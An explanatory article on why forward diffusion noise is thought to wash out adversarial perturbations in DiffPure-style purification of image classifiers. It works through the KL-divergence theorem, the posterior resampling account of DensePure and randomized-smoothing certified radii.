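# Why forward diffusion noise should wash out adversarial perturbations

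## Adversarial perturbations, diffusion models and distances between distributions

Diffusion-based purification defends image classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker chooses in order to make the classifier err. The defense adds random noise to an incoming image, removes the noise with a generative model, and passes the result to the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, together with a theorem meant to explain why it works. The theorem concerns the distance between the probability distributions of clean and attacked images.

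### Perturbations and budgets

The classifiers are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient of its error with respect to every pixel, which is how much the error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The finished picture usually looks unchanged to a person.

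An attacker who could change the image without limit could paste in a picture of a truck, so every evaluation limits the change. The most common limit caps the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes, the usual cap is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the cap allows a change of eight steps up or down, about 3 percent of the range. Even under this cap, AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, left an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with no correct answers when Nie and colleagues ran it.

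Diffusion models often use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead. That range is twice as wide, so the same eight steps become 16/255, or about 0.063. This factor of two matters when comparing the perturbation with the noise a diffusion model adds. All such comparisons here use the scale from −1 to 1.

Some evaluations cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Nie and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (three colors at 1,024 positions), and changing each by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. The per-pixel limit therefore allows a considerably longer perturbation.

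### Purification and its evaluation

DiffPure runs a fixed noising process on an image, perturbed or not, up to a chosen purification time t*. A learned denoising process then runs from t* back to zero, and the classifier labels the result. Time runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and Nie and colleagues set t* = 0.1 for the 8/255 perturbation budget on CIFAR-10. They used an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either. Adversarial training, the main rival, trains the classifier on attacked images, which ties it to the kind of attack used in training.

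Researchers evaluate such a defense by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images classified correctly with the purifier switched on, and its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images classified correctly. For one common CIFAR-10 classifier, Nie and colleagues reported 89.0 percent clean accuracy and 70.6 percent robust accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) notes that later attacks lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification.

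Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a high number may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) observes that evaluations without strong, tailored attacks have often overstated the robustness of defenses. Researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the whole defense, here both the purifier and the classifier. The attacker computes gradients from the classifier's error back through each denoising step to the original pixels.

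Randomness makes this harder because the purifier draws new noise on every run. The same image therefore yields a different gradient each time, and a step that helps against one draw may fail against the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random runs before each step. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs, after looking for the number beyond which robust accuracy stopped falling. If the runs are independent, averaging 20 of them reduces the random scatter in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. The attacker still cannot predict the noise that the defense will draw when it receives the finished image.

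### Forward noising

A diffusion model consists of a fixed process that turns images into noise and a learned process that runs the other way. The fixed process, forward noising, shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise. At time t it turns an image x into

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds).

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel value, and β is a positive function, chosen in advance, that controls how fast noise is added. At t = 0, α equals 1 and the image is intact. As t grows, α falls toward zero, so the image term shrinks and the noise term grows. The squares of the two coefficients add up to one, which keeps the variance of the pixel values roughly constant, so this is called the variance-preserving process.

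The shrinking makes it awkward to compare noise with perturbation, because the perturbation shrinks along with the image. Dividing x(t) by √α(t) undoes this and leaves x + σₜε, with

σₜ² = (1 − α(t)) / α(t).

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) write the forward process in this form in *DensePure*. The effective noise level σₜ is the standard deviation of the noise in the units of the original image. A common choice is to let β rise linearly from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1. At t = 0.1, α is then about 0.90 and σₜ about 0.34. The CIFAR-10 budget allows each pixel value to change by at most 0.063, so the typical noise in that value is more than five times as large. By t = 1, α has dropped to about 0.00004 and practically nothing of the image is left.

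### The score and the denoising process

The denoising process cannot simply subtract the added noise, because it has only the noised image to work from. It relies instead on the score. If pₜ is the probability density of clean images after forward noising to time t, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log pₜ(x). The score has one entry per pixel value and points in the direction in which the density of noised images increases fastest.

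For a single Gaussian pixel with mean m and variance v the score is −(x − m)/v, so it points back toward the mean, and more strongly the further away x lies. Real images have no such formula. A neural network estimates the score instead, and it learns to do so from training images to which the trainers have added known noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that once the forward process is fixed, the score is the only unknown in the equation that reverses it. For one small step h backward in time, this reverse-time equation reads

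x(t − h) ≈ x(t) + β(t)h · [½x(t) + ∇ log pₜ(x(t))] + √(β(t)h) · ε.

The term ½x(t) undoes the shrinking. The score term pulls the image toward regions where noised clean images are dense. The last term adds a little noise, but the score term outweighs it as t approaches zero, so the image ends up looking clean. Nie and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, so purification from t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps.

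With an exact score, and starting from noised clean images, the reverse process passes through the same distributions as forward noising in the opposite order and ends at the distribution of clean images. This guarantee applies to the whole population, so a single noised cat need not come back as the same cat, and two runs from the same noised image generally end in different pictures. Purification does not quite meet the starting condition, because its noised images may have been attacked, while the network was trained on clean ones. How much that matters depends on how close the distribution of noised attacked images is to that of noised clean images, which requires a measure of distance between distributions.

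### KL divergence, total variation and the data-processing inequality

Picking a clean image at random gives one distribution, P. Picking a clean image at random and then attacking it gives another, Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, with densities p and q, is

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx.

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each draw is under P than under Q. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it generally changes if P and Q are swapped. It is infinite if P can produce images in a region to which Q gives no probability. Adding Gaussian noise removes this last problem because it gives every region some probability.

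If a single pixel's clean values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03, and an attack adds 0.06 to each value, which is close to the full budget, then the attacked values follow a Gaussian with mean 0.06 and the same variance. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence formula in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) reduces to the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. Here that is 0.0036/0.0018 = 2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

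Total variation distance is easier to read. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and it equals half the area between the two density curves:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

The total variation distance lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions is "the value exceeds 0.03", the midpoint between the means. Its probability is 0.16 for clean values and 0.84 for attacked ones, so the distance is 0.68. If a value is equally likely to be clean or attacked, the best strategy for guessing which it is from that value alone is right 84 percent of the time.

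Now give both distributions the same forward noising. After rescaling, the means stay 0.06 apart, while the variance of each grows from 0.03² to 0.03² + σₜ². With the same linear β as before, the distances fall quickly:

| Time t | α(t) | Effective noise σₜ | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.045 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.971 | 0.17 | 0.058 | 0.13 |
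| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.34 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.396 | 1.23 | 0.0012 | 0.019 |

At t = 0.1, the best possible guess about this one pixel is right 53.5 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

The distances never rise because of a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. If two distributions pass through the same process, random or not, the divergence between the outputs cannot exceed the divergence between the inputs. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for a family of divergences that includes KL, and it also holds for total variation. In the guessing game, the inequality holds because a guesser who sees the original value could always add the noise privately before answering. Seeing the noisy value instead therefore cannot improve the best guess. Both distributions must go through the same process, because a process that treated attacked images differently could increase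 the divergence.

The inequality alone doesn't determine how fast the distance declines, or whether it declines at all. For example, multiplying an image by √α(t) changes neither distance, because dividing by the same factor recovers the original. All of the decline in the table comes from the Gaussian noise.

A second theorem, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the total variation distance above by the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. For the pixel at t = 0.1, this upper bound is 0.088, and the true distance is 0.070.

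KL divergence adds up over independent components, so it can be much larger for a whole image than for one pixel. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image behaved like the pixel in the table, independently of one another, the total would start at 6,144 nats and still be about 47 nats at t = 0.1. Real pixels depend heavily on their neighbors, so these totals are only an illustration, but they show that a divergence can fall by a factor of 130 and remain large.

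Nie and colleagues proved that, for any attack, the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images keeps falling as forward diffusion adds noise. Robust accuracy, however, is measured on individual images, each with one correct label and a perturbation that the attacker fitted to the defense. It is therefore unclear what a falling divergence proves about a defended classifier.

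## The wash-out argument at its strongest

Forward noising removes an image's local structure, such as fine texture, before its large shapes. Nie and colleagues guessed that adversarial perturbations are also small local structures, so the noise should smooth them away along with the texture. They then took their theorem as confirmation that the growing noise "washes out" the perturbation.

A rough calculation shows why large shapes outlast small ones. At t = 0.1, the effective noise of 0.34 easily hides a change of 0.063 in a single pixel value. Averaging over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of 16, to about 0.02, so a difference of several tenths between a bright sky and a dark wing remains visible. A perturbation that shifted the whole patch by 0.063 in one direction would also stand out from the averaged noise, so the intuition, unlike the theorem, depends on perturbations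 being fine-grained.

### The theorem

In continuous time, forward noising follows a stochastic differential equation, which specifies how an image x changes over a very short time dt:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw.

The drift f moves the image predictably. The second term adds fresh Gaussian noise with variance g(t)² dt to every pixel value. In the variance-preserving process, f = −½β(t)x, which gradually shrinks the image, and g(t)² = β(t).

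Let pₜ be the density of images at time t if the process starts from clean images, and qₜ the density if it starts from attacked ones. Theorem 3.1 of Nie and colleagues states that

d/dt KL(pₜ‖qₜ) ≤ 0,

with equality only when pₜ = qₜ. The data-processing inequality already rules out an increase, but it allows the divergence to stay where it is. Theorem 3.1 adds that the divergence keeps falling as long as any difference remains.

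### The proof

The proof follows one in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021), which was about training image generators. Lyu had already derived the central identity for plain Gaussian noise in *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012).

It starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes when every individual image follows the stochastic equation above:

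∂pₜ/∂t = −∇·(f pₜ) + ½g² Δpₜ.

The operator ∇· measures the net flow out of a point, so the first term accounts for probability that the drift carries in and out. Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. It is positive where the density is lower than in the surroundings, so the second term fills in valleys and wears down peaks. Because Δpₜ equals ∇·(pₜ∇log pₜ), the two terms combine into one:

∂pₜ/∂t = −∇·(pₜ vₚ), where vₚ = f − ½g² ∇log pₜ.

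Probability thus behaves like a fluid with velocity vₚ. Part of that velocity is the drift, and the rest points against the score, away from crowded regions. The attacked density obeys the same equation with its own velocity, v_q = f − ½g² ∇log qₜ. Both densities have the same f and g, so the drift cancels when one velocity is subtracted from the other:

vₚ − v_q = −½g² (∇log pₜ − ∇log qₜ).

The next step is to differentiate the KL divergence with respect to time, which gives

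d/dt KL(pₜ‖qₜ) = ∫ (∂pₜ/∂t) log(pₜ/qₜ) dx + ∫ (∂pₜ/∂t) dx − ∫ (pₜ/qₜ)(∂qₜ/∂t) dx.

The middle integral is zero because the total probability is always 1. Substituting the fluid equations into the other two leaves expressions of the form "net outflow times a function". Integration by parts moves the derivative from the flow onto the function, so that

- the first integral becomes ∫ pₜ vₚ · ∇log(pₜ/qₜ) dx, and
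- the last one, with its minus sign, becomes −∫ pₜ v_q · ∇log(pₜ/qₜ) dx.

Their sum contains only the difference of the velocities. Inserting the expression for that difference gives the result:

d/dt KL(pₜ‖qₜ) = −½ g(t)² D_F(pₜ‖qₜ),

D_F(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ‖∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x)‖² dx.

D_F is the Fisher divergence, which is the squared distance between the scores of the two distributions, averaged over points drawn from p. Lai and colleagues note that it does not depend on normalization constants, since taking the gradient of a log-density removes any constant factor in the density. The Fisher divergence is never negative. If it is zero, the two log-densities have the same gradient everywhere, so they differ at most by a constant, and that constant must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. The right-hand side is therefore negative unless pₜ = qₜ, which proves the theorem.

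*Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) does the same calculation separately for the drift and the noise, and the noise again accounts for the whole decrease.

We can check this by hand for the single pixel from the earlier example, which has a standard deviation of 0.03 and a shift of 0.06. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the scores differ everywhere by the gap between the means divided by the variance. At t = 0 this is 0.06/0.0009, or about 67, and the Fisher divergence is its square, about 4,400. With β(0) = 0.1, the KL divergence starts at 2 nats and falls at a rate of 222 nats per unit of time, so it drops by about 0.22 nats in the first thousandth of the process. By t = 0.1 the Fisher divergence has dropped to 0.30 and the rate to 0.31 nats per unit of time, although β has grown to about 2.1. The noise removes most of the difference early in the process.

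Adding up the losses over time gives an exact account of the divergence, which Song and colleagues state in integral form:

KL(p₀‖q₀) = KL(pₜ‖qₜ) + ½ ∫₀ᵗ g(s)² D_F(pₛ‖qₛ) ds.

The divergence at the start equals what is left at time t plus what the noise has removed.

### Smoothness, decay and a version in discrete steps

Integration by parts also produces a boundary term at infinity, which has to vanish. Nie and colleagues therefore assume that both densities are smooth and decay fast, in the sense that pₜ times each component of its score tends to zero far from the origin, and likewise for qₜ. Song and colleagues list more assumptions, including continuous second derivatives, finite variances, a noise strength g that never reaches zero, and scores that grow at most linearly and change at a bounded rate.

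Image files break the first of these conditions at t = 0. Their pixel values are whole numbers, so the original distribution consists of isolated points and has no density. Adding any amount of Gaussian noise gives it one. In *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling*, Schaeffer, Rosa and Valle (2025) point out that for data confined to a bounded region, such as images, the score changes at a bounded rate at every t > 0. The data-processing inequality applies from t = 0 because it doesn't require smoothness.

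*LoRID* (2024), which proposes a variant of diffusion purification, gives a proof without derivatives for a process that adds noise in separate steps, as many diffusion models do in practice. The proof uses the joint distribution of the images before and after a step. Given the earlier image, the later one has the same distribution whether or not there was an attack, so the KL divergence between the clean and attacked joint distributions equals the divergence before the step. The joint divergence also equals the divergence after the step plus the average divergence between the clean and attacked distributions of the earlier image given the later one. This average cannot be negative, so the divergence after the step is no larger than before. The average is also the amount by which the divergence falls, and it measures how differently one would guess the earlier image from the later one depending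 on whether one assumed clean or attacked images.

### From noised images back to clean ones

Theorem 3.1 ends at t*, where the two distributions of noisy images are closer together than the original distributions were. A standard classifier cannot label these images reliably because of the added noise. Nie and colleagues add only that the reverse process can recover the clean data from them, but leave the short supporting argument implicit.

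Let P′ and Q′ be the distributions P (clean images) and Q (attacked images) after forward noising to t*. Suppose that the denoising process uses the exact score of noised clean images. If it starts from P′, it ends at P. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for a whole family of denoising processes, which differ in how much fresh noise they add along the way. If it starts from Q′, it ends at some distribution Q̂, that of the purified attacked images. P and Q̂ are therefore the outputs of one and the same random process, applied to P′ and Q′. The data-processing inequality then gives

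KL(P‖Q̂) ≤ KL(P′‖Q′) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

The distribution of purified attacked images is at least as close to the distribution of clean images as the two noised distributions were to each other. The same chain of inequalities holds for total variation distance.

Denoising usually reduces the divergence further. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the KL divergence keeps falling during denoising, by the same formula as before, at a rate of ½γg² times the Fisher divergence. The factor γ sets the amount of fresh noise. It is 1 for the standard reverse process, which DiffPure uses, and 0 for a deterministic version, in which the divergence stays constant. For the example pixel, where the outcome can be calculated exactly, standard denoising from t = 0.1 with the exact score lowers the KL divergence from 0.015 nats to 0.00012. The gap between the means shrinks from 0.06 to 0.0005, and the best possible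 guess about whether a purified value comes from a clean or an attacked pixel is right 50.3 percent of the time. The purified pixel also keeps hardly any information about its original value, which becomes important once an image has a class to preserve. Nie and colleagues also found random denoising far more robust than deterministic denoising in practice, but another account of the defense explains that result differently.

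Real denoising relies on a network s that only approximates the score, and the network's training included no attacked images. A bound by Song and colleagues helps here. They proved it for image generation, which starts from pure noise, but the same proof works if denoising starts from noised attacked images at t*. It gives

KL(P‖Q̂) ≤ KL(P′‖Q′) + ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖∇log pₜ(x) − s(x, t)‖² dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to t*. The extra term is the squared error of the network, and the average E is over noised clean images. These are exactly the images on which the network was trained to be accurate, so it does not also have to be accurate on attacked ones. The bound ignores the numerical error from taking a finite number of steps.

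The argument is stronger still when applied to each class separately, because it then limits how much an attack can change the classifier's labels. For example, clean cat images and their attacked versions pass through the same noising, imperfect denoising and classifier, which together form a single random process. By the data-processing inequality, the share of images labeled "cat" can differ between the two groups by no more than the total variation distance between the noised clean cats and the noised attacked cats. Averaged over all classes, robust accuracy can therefore fall below clean accuracy by no more than the average of these distances, provided that the attacker cannot foresee the noise. This version does not require an exact score. If the distances at t* are small, a classifier that is accurate on purified clean images will be nearly as accurate on purified attacked ones. However,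 the theorem gives no rate, so it does not establish that the distances are small enough at a usable t*.

### Independence from the classifier and the attack

The proof uses the attacked distribution Q only as a second starting point for forward noising, and it involves no classifier, label or perturbation budget. Q can be any distribution that meets the technical conditions, so the theorem also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

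This matches how Nie and colleagues present the defense, as something that can be added to existing classifiers without retraining them. With adversarial training, a new kind of attack may require retraining the classifier, which takes considerable compute.

The theorem also gives a reason to expect that a suitable t* exists. By t = 1 both distributions are very close to the same standard Gaussian, so the divergence between them must have dropped below any reasonable tolerance by then. Nie and colleagues would stop adding noise as soon as this happens, because more noise also destroys the content of the image. A second theorem in their paper bounds how far a purified image can lie from the original, and this bound grows with t*.

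### The original results

DiffPure's headline result on CIFAR-10 is 89.02 percent clean accuracy and 70.64 percent robust accuracy against AutoAttack, using WideResNet-28-10, a common classifier network. Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but robust accuracy on a random sample of 512 test images, because attacking the full defense takes a lot of computation. The best adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture and no extra training data reached 87.50 percent clean accuracy and 65.24 percent robust accuracy. DiffPure's lead in robust accuracy corresponds to about 28 of the 512 images, and later attacks lowered its robust accuracy.

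On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget was 4/255 and t* was 0.15. DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 40.93 percent with a ResNet-50 classifier, against 37.89 percent for the best adversarially trained competitor. With a small vision transformer, the figures were 43.18 and 35.50 percent.

Using several kinds of attack tests the claim of generality more directly. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with classifiers that were each trained against one kind of attack, all on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50. One attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and another limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The third, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly. DiffPure used t* = 0.125 throughout.

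| Defense | Clean accuracy | Per-pixel attack | Euclidean attack | Spatial attack (StAdv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against per-pixel attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained against Euclidean attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Trained against spatial attacks | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

*All figures are percentages. The columns for attacks give robust accuracy.*

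Each adversarially trained classifier does best against the kind of attack it was trained on, and most do very badly against spatial attacks. DiffPure leads in every column, although its lead against spatial attacks is small. We would expect this pattern if noise washes out perturbations of any form, but any mechanism that works regardless of the perturbation's form would produce a similar one, so the pattern is not specific evidence for a falling KL divergence. In the headline test, robust accuracy was still 18 points below clean accuracy, so noising up to t* = 0.1 did not make the attack harmless.

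### Later uses of the argument

Within months, Wu, Ye and Gu (2022) took up the theorem in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*. They prove the identity between the KL divergence and the Fisher divergence again and also apply it to the denoising process. They compare the defense's outputs for one image and its attacked version, whereas Nie and colleagues compared whole populations. They conclude that these outputs become more alike with longer noising and repeated purification. They also argue that denoising cannot undo the effect of the noise because it is only post-processing.

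Even so, they suspected that the noised image still carries traces of the attack, so their own defense starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. In their tests, robust accuracy was 91.89 percent when guided denoising started from pure noise and 83.68 percent when it started from the attacked image. These tests used a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the numbers are not comparable with those for DiffPure. But they suggest that much of the perturbation can remain at the noise levels people use, even as the divergence falls.

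The argument reached audio the following year, when *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which purifies recordings before a network recognizes the spoken command. The paper also restated the theorem in an appendix. On recordings of spoken digits, AudioPure kept a robust accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 71 percent for adversarial training, against an adaptive attack of 100 gradient steps that limited the change to each sample of the waveform. When the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the figures were 84 and 65 percent. Larger perturbations also needed more noise, as the wash-out argument predicts. In a test with a shorter attack, a single noising step gave the best robust accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget, while five steps worked best at a budget eight times as large.

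*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares the full AudioPure defense with a version that adds the noise but skips the denoising. It tests them on speaker verification, the task of checking whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. The error rates under attack differed little, so most of the protection came from the noise. This fits the wash-out argument well, although the experiment measured error rates, not the distance between distributions.

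Many papers now give the theorem as the standard explanation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), a critical study of how to test such defenses, states that more noise brings the noisy attacked example and the true example closer in distribution, so the denoised examples are likely to be similar. This inference moves from populations to individual images. Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, cite the monotonic fall of the KL divergence and suggest that this is why diffusion purification is robust.

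Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion for well-trained diffusion models in *NADD*, a paper on purification with larger amounts of noise. In their reading, forward noising eliminates the perturbation, and the purified images come from the true data distribution. They add that the theorem does not guarantee that a purified image keeps the original's class.

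## The account based on resampling from likely images

The wash-out argument compares two populations of images, so even a very small distance between them doesn't determine what happens to any one picture. Xiao and colleagues instead start from a single attacked image and ask which clean images denoising can turn it into, and how often. They answer that denoising draws from a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each clean image given the noisy one. On this account, the defense works because denoising usually produces a common kind of image close to the input, and such images mostly have the right label.

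### The posterior formula

Forward noising to time t turns a clean image x into a particular noisy image z with a density proportional to

exp(−‖z − √α(t)·x‖² / (2(1 − α(t)))).

With the exact score, the starting point and endpoint of the reverse process have the same joint distribution as a noisy image and the clean image it came from. A run that starts at z therefore ends at x with the probability that z came from x. By Bayes' rule, for a fixed z, this probability is proportional to the density p(x) of clean images times the density with which noising x produces z.

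Xiao and colleagues start the denoising at z = √α(t)·x_a, which is the attacked image after shrinking but without any added noise. The factor √α(t) then comes out of the squared distance, and α(t)/(1 − α(t)) equals 1/σₜ². This gives their Theorem 3.1:

p(x | x_a) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σₜ²)).

The factor p(x) is zero for pictures that never occur among clean images. An exact denoiser cannot return such a picture, so it removes any perturbation that resembles nothing in natural images. The exponential factor decreases with distance from the input. At a low noise level it falls off steeply, and the nearest clean image is the most likely output almost regardless of how common it is. At a high noise level it is nearly flat, so common images are the most likely outputs even when they are far from the input.

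The formula treats the difference between x and x_a as Gaussian noise. Random noise hardly ever points straight at an image with a different label, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that does.

### Density against distance

Suppose only two clean images are close enough to matter, A with the correct label and B with a wrong one. The attacked image lies on the line between them, at a distance of 1.0 from A and 0.8 from B, with pixel values from −1 to 1. At t = 0.1, 2σₜ² is about 0.231, so the distance factor is exp(−1/0.231) ≈ 0.013 for A and exp(−0.64/0.231) ≈ 0.063 for B. Based on distance alone, B is almost five times as likely as A.

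If A is 20 times as likely as B among clean images, the odds turn around to 4.2 to 1 in favor of A, and denoising returns the correct image 81 percent of the time. If A is only twice as likely, the odds are 0.42 to 1 and the share drops to 30 percent. The noise level matters as much as the density:

| Time t | σₜ | Attacked image returns as A (A 20 times as likely) | Attacked image returns as A (A twice as likely) | Clean image B returns as B (A 20 times as likely) |
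|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 81% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 95% | 64% | 13% |

More noise flattens the distance factor and removes the advantage the attacker gained by moving toward B. But the last column shows that at t = 0.3, even an unattacked image of B usually comes back as A, because A is more common.

DiffPure adds fresh noise before denoising, which Theorem 3.1 leaves out. The formula still holds, but its center moves from x_a to x_a + σₜε. In the example, this shifts the log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5.3, the distance between A and B divided by σₜ. The log-odds are only 1.4, so the 81 percent at t = 0.1 becomes about 60 percent. With an exact score, the fresh noise only makes the choice between A and B more random. The noise is still useful because the denoising network was trained on noised images, so its input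 should be noised too, and because it makes a guarantee possible.

### The region that purifies to the right label

For their next theorem, Xiao and colleagues replace the random draw with the single most likely image under the posterior. Let x₀ be a clean image with the right label and x′ one with a wrong label. The posterior prefers x₀ if

(x_a − x₀)·(x′ − x₀) < σₜ² log(p(x₀)/p(x′)) + ½‖x′ − x₀‖².

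This follows from taking logarithms of the two posterior densities and canceling the terms they share. For each x′, the condition describes a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. An attacked image that satisfies the condition for every wrongly labeled x′ lies in the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex.

Each correctly labeled clean image has its own convex region of this kind. According to Theorem 3.3, the most likely image has the right label if and only if the input falls in the union of these regions. An attacked image of a cat may therefore be restored as an image of a different cat and still have the correct label.

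Dividing the condition by the distance D between x₀ and x′ shows how far an attacker can move straight toward x′ before the posterior switches sides:

D/2 + σₜ² log(p(x₀)/p(x′)) / D.

If A and B have equal densities, the boundary lies halfway between them. In the example, D is 1.8, and at t = 0.1 the boundary lies 1.09 from A if A is 20 times as likely as B, and 0.94 if it is twice as likely. The attacked image, at 1.0, is therefore inside A's region only in the first case. Density enters only through its logarithm, so even a hundredfold advantage moves the boundary by 0.30. A rare image can lie outside its own region, as B did at t = 0.3, where the density term exceeds D²/2 even without an attack.

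The union may be much larger than any one of its parts, so Xiao and colleagues expect more robustness than earlier analyses gave. However, finding the largest safe distance within the union is computationally intractable in general, and nobody knows the density p of natural images. The theorem therefore shows what robustness depends on but doesn't give a value for a particular image.

### One draw or many

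The most likely image and a random draw can belong to different classes. If the posterior gives 20 percent to each of three cat pictures and 40 percent to one truck, the most likely image is the truck, but a random draw is a cat 60 percent of the time. In the earlier example, the most likely image is always A at t = 0.1, while a random draw is wrong in 19 percent of runs. Theorem 3.3 does not cover these failures, which can affect DiffPure because it makes a single random draw.

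Xiao and colleagues' defense, also called DensePure, denoises the same noisy image 40 times with different random seeds, classifies each result and takes a majority vote. Even five votes would raise the 81 percent in the example to 95 percent, but would also lower the 30 percent to 16 percent, because voting favors whichever label is already most likely.

With an exact score, many samples and a classifier that makes no errors on clean images, the vote returns the label with the highest total posterior probability. For natural images with added noise, no method that uses only the noisy image can be more accurate on average. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason for resampling, though it concerns accuracy under random noise rather than under attack.

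### When the score is only approximate

The results so far assume the exact score. In Theorem 3.4, Xiao and colleagues show that, for a learned network, the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the network's output distribution equals the error term from the bound by Song and colleagues, with g(t)² replaced by a weight from the training objective. A network with low training loss should therefore produce nearly the right posterior.

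However, that term averages the network's squared error over noised natural images, while the claim concerns denoising from one attacked image. For a fixed starting point, the same kind of derivation, which uses Girsanov's theorem to compare random processes with different drifts, gives an average over the denoising paths that begin there. The error on those paths could be large even if the average error over noised natural images is low. The starting point in Theorem 3.1, √α(t)·x_a, is unusual even without an attack because it contains no added noise, whereas a typical noised CIFAR-10 image at t = 0.1 contains noise of length about 18.

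An attacker can look for starting points where the network makes errors, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that ordinary gradient attacks do this. The posterior formula is therefore more accurate for an ideal denoiser than for a real one under attack.

### A guarantee from overlapping noise

One form of the noise argument does give a guarantee for a single image, and it needs neither an exact score nor any knowledge of p. Take an image x and the same image with a perturbation d, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both. The two resulting clouds have the same shape and differ only along the direction of d. The event whose probability differs most between them is that the noisy image falls on the far side of the plane halfway between the centers. Its probability is Φ(‖d‖/(2σ)) for one cloud and 1 − Φ(‖d‖/(2σ)) for the other, where Φ is the cumulative distribution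 function of the standard Gaussian. The total variation distance is therefore

2Φ(‖d‖/(2σ)) − 1.

By the data-processing inequality, no denoiser or classifier that follows can increase this distance. Suppose that a defense labels the noised clean image correctly in 99 percent of runs and that σ = 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.25 gives a distance of 0.38, so the defense still returns the right label in at least 61 percent of runs. At length 0.5 the distance is 0.68, and the same subtraction guarantees only 31 percent. (Work on certified robustness uses pixel values from 0 to 1, and so do all lengths and noise levels from here on. On that scale DiffPure's effective noise on CIFAR-10 is 0.17.)

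*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a sharper bound. Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the label the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Suppose the base classifier labels the noised clean image correctly with probability p_A. The bound comes from finding which classifier with that property does worst after a shift by d.

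An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best statistical test, shows that the worst case has a flat decision boundary at right angles to d. Its probability of returning the correct label after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖d‖ is smaller than the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. For a perturbation of length 0.5, the correct label has a probability of at least 63 percent, compared with at least 31 percent under the cruder bound. If the runner-up label has probability p_B, a more general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

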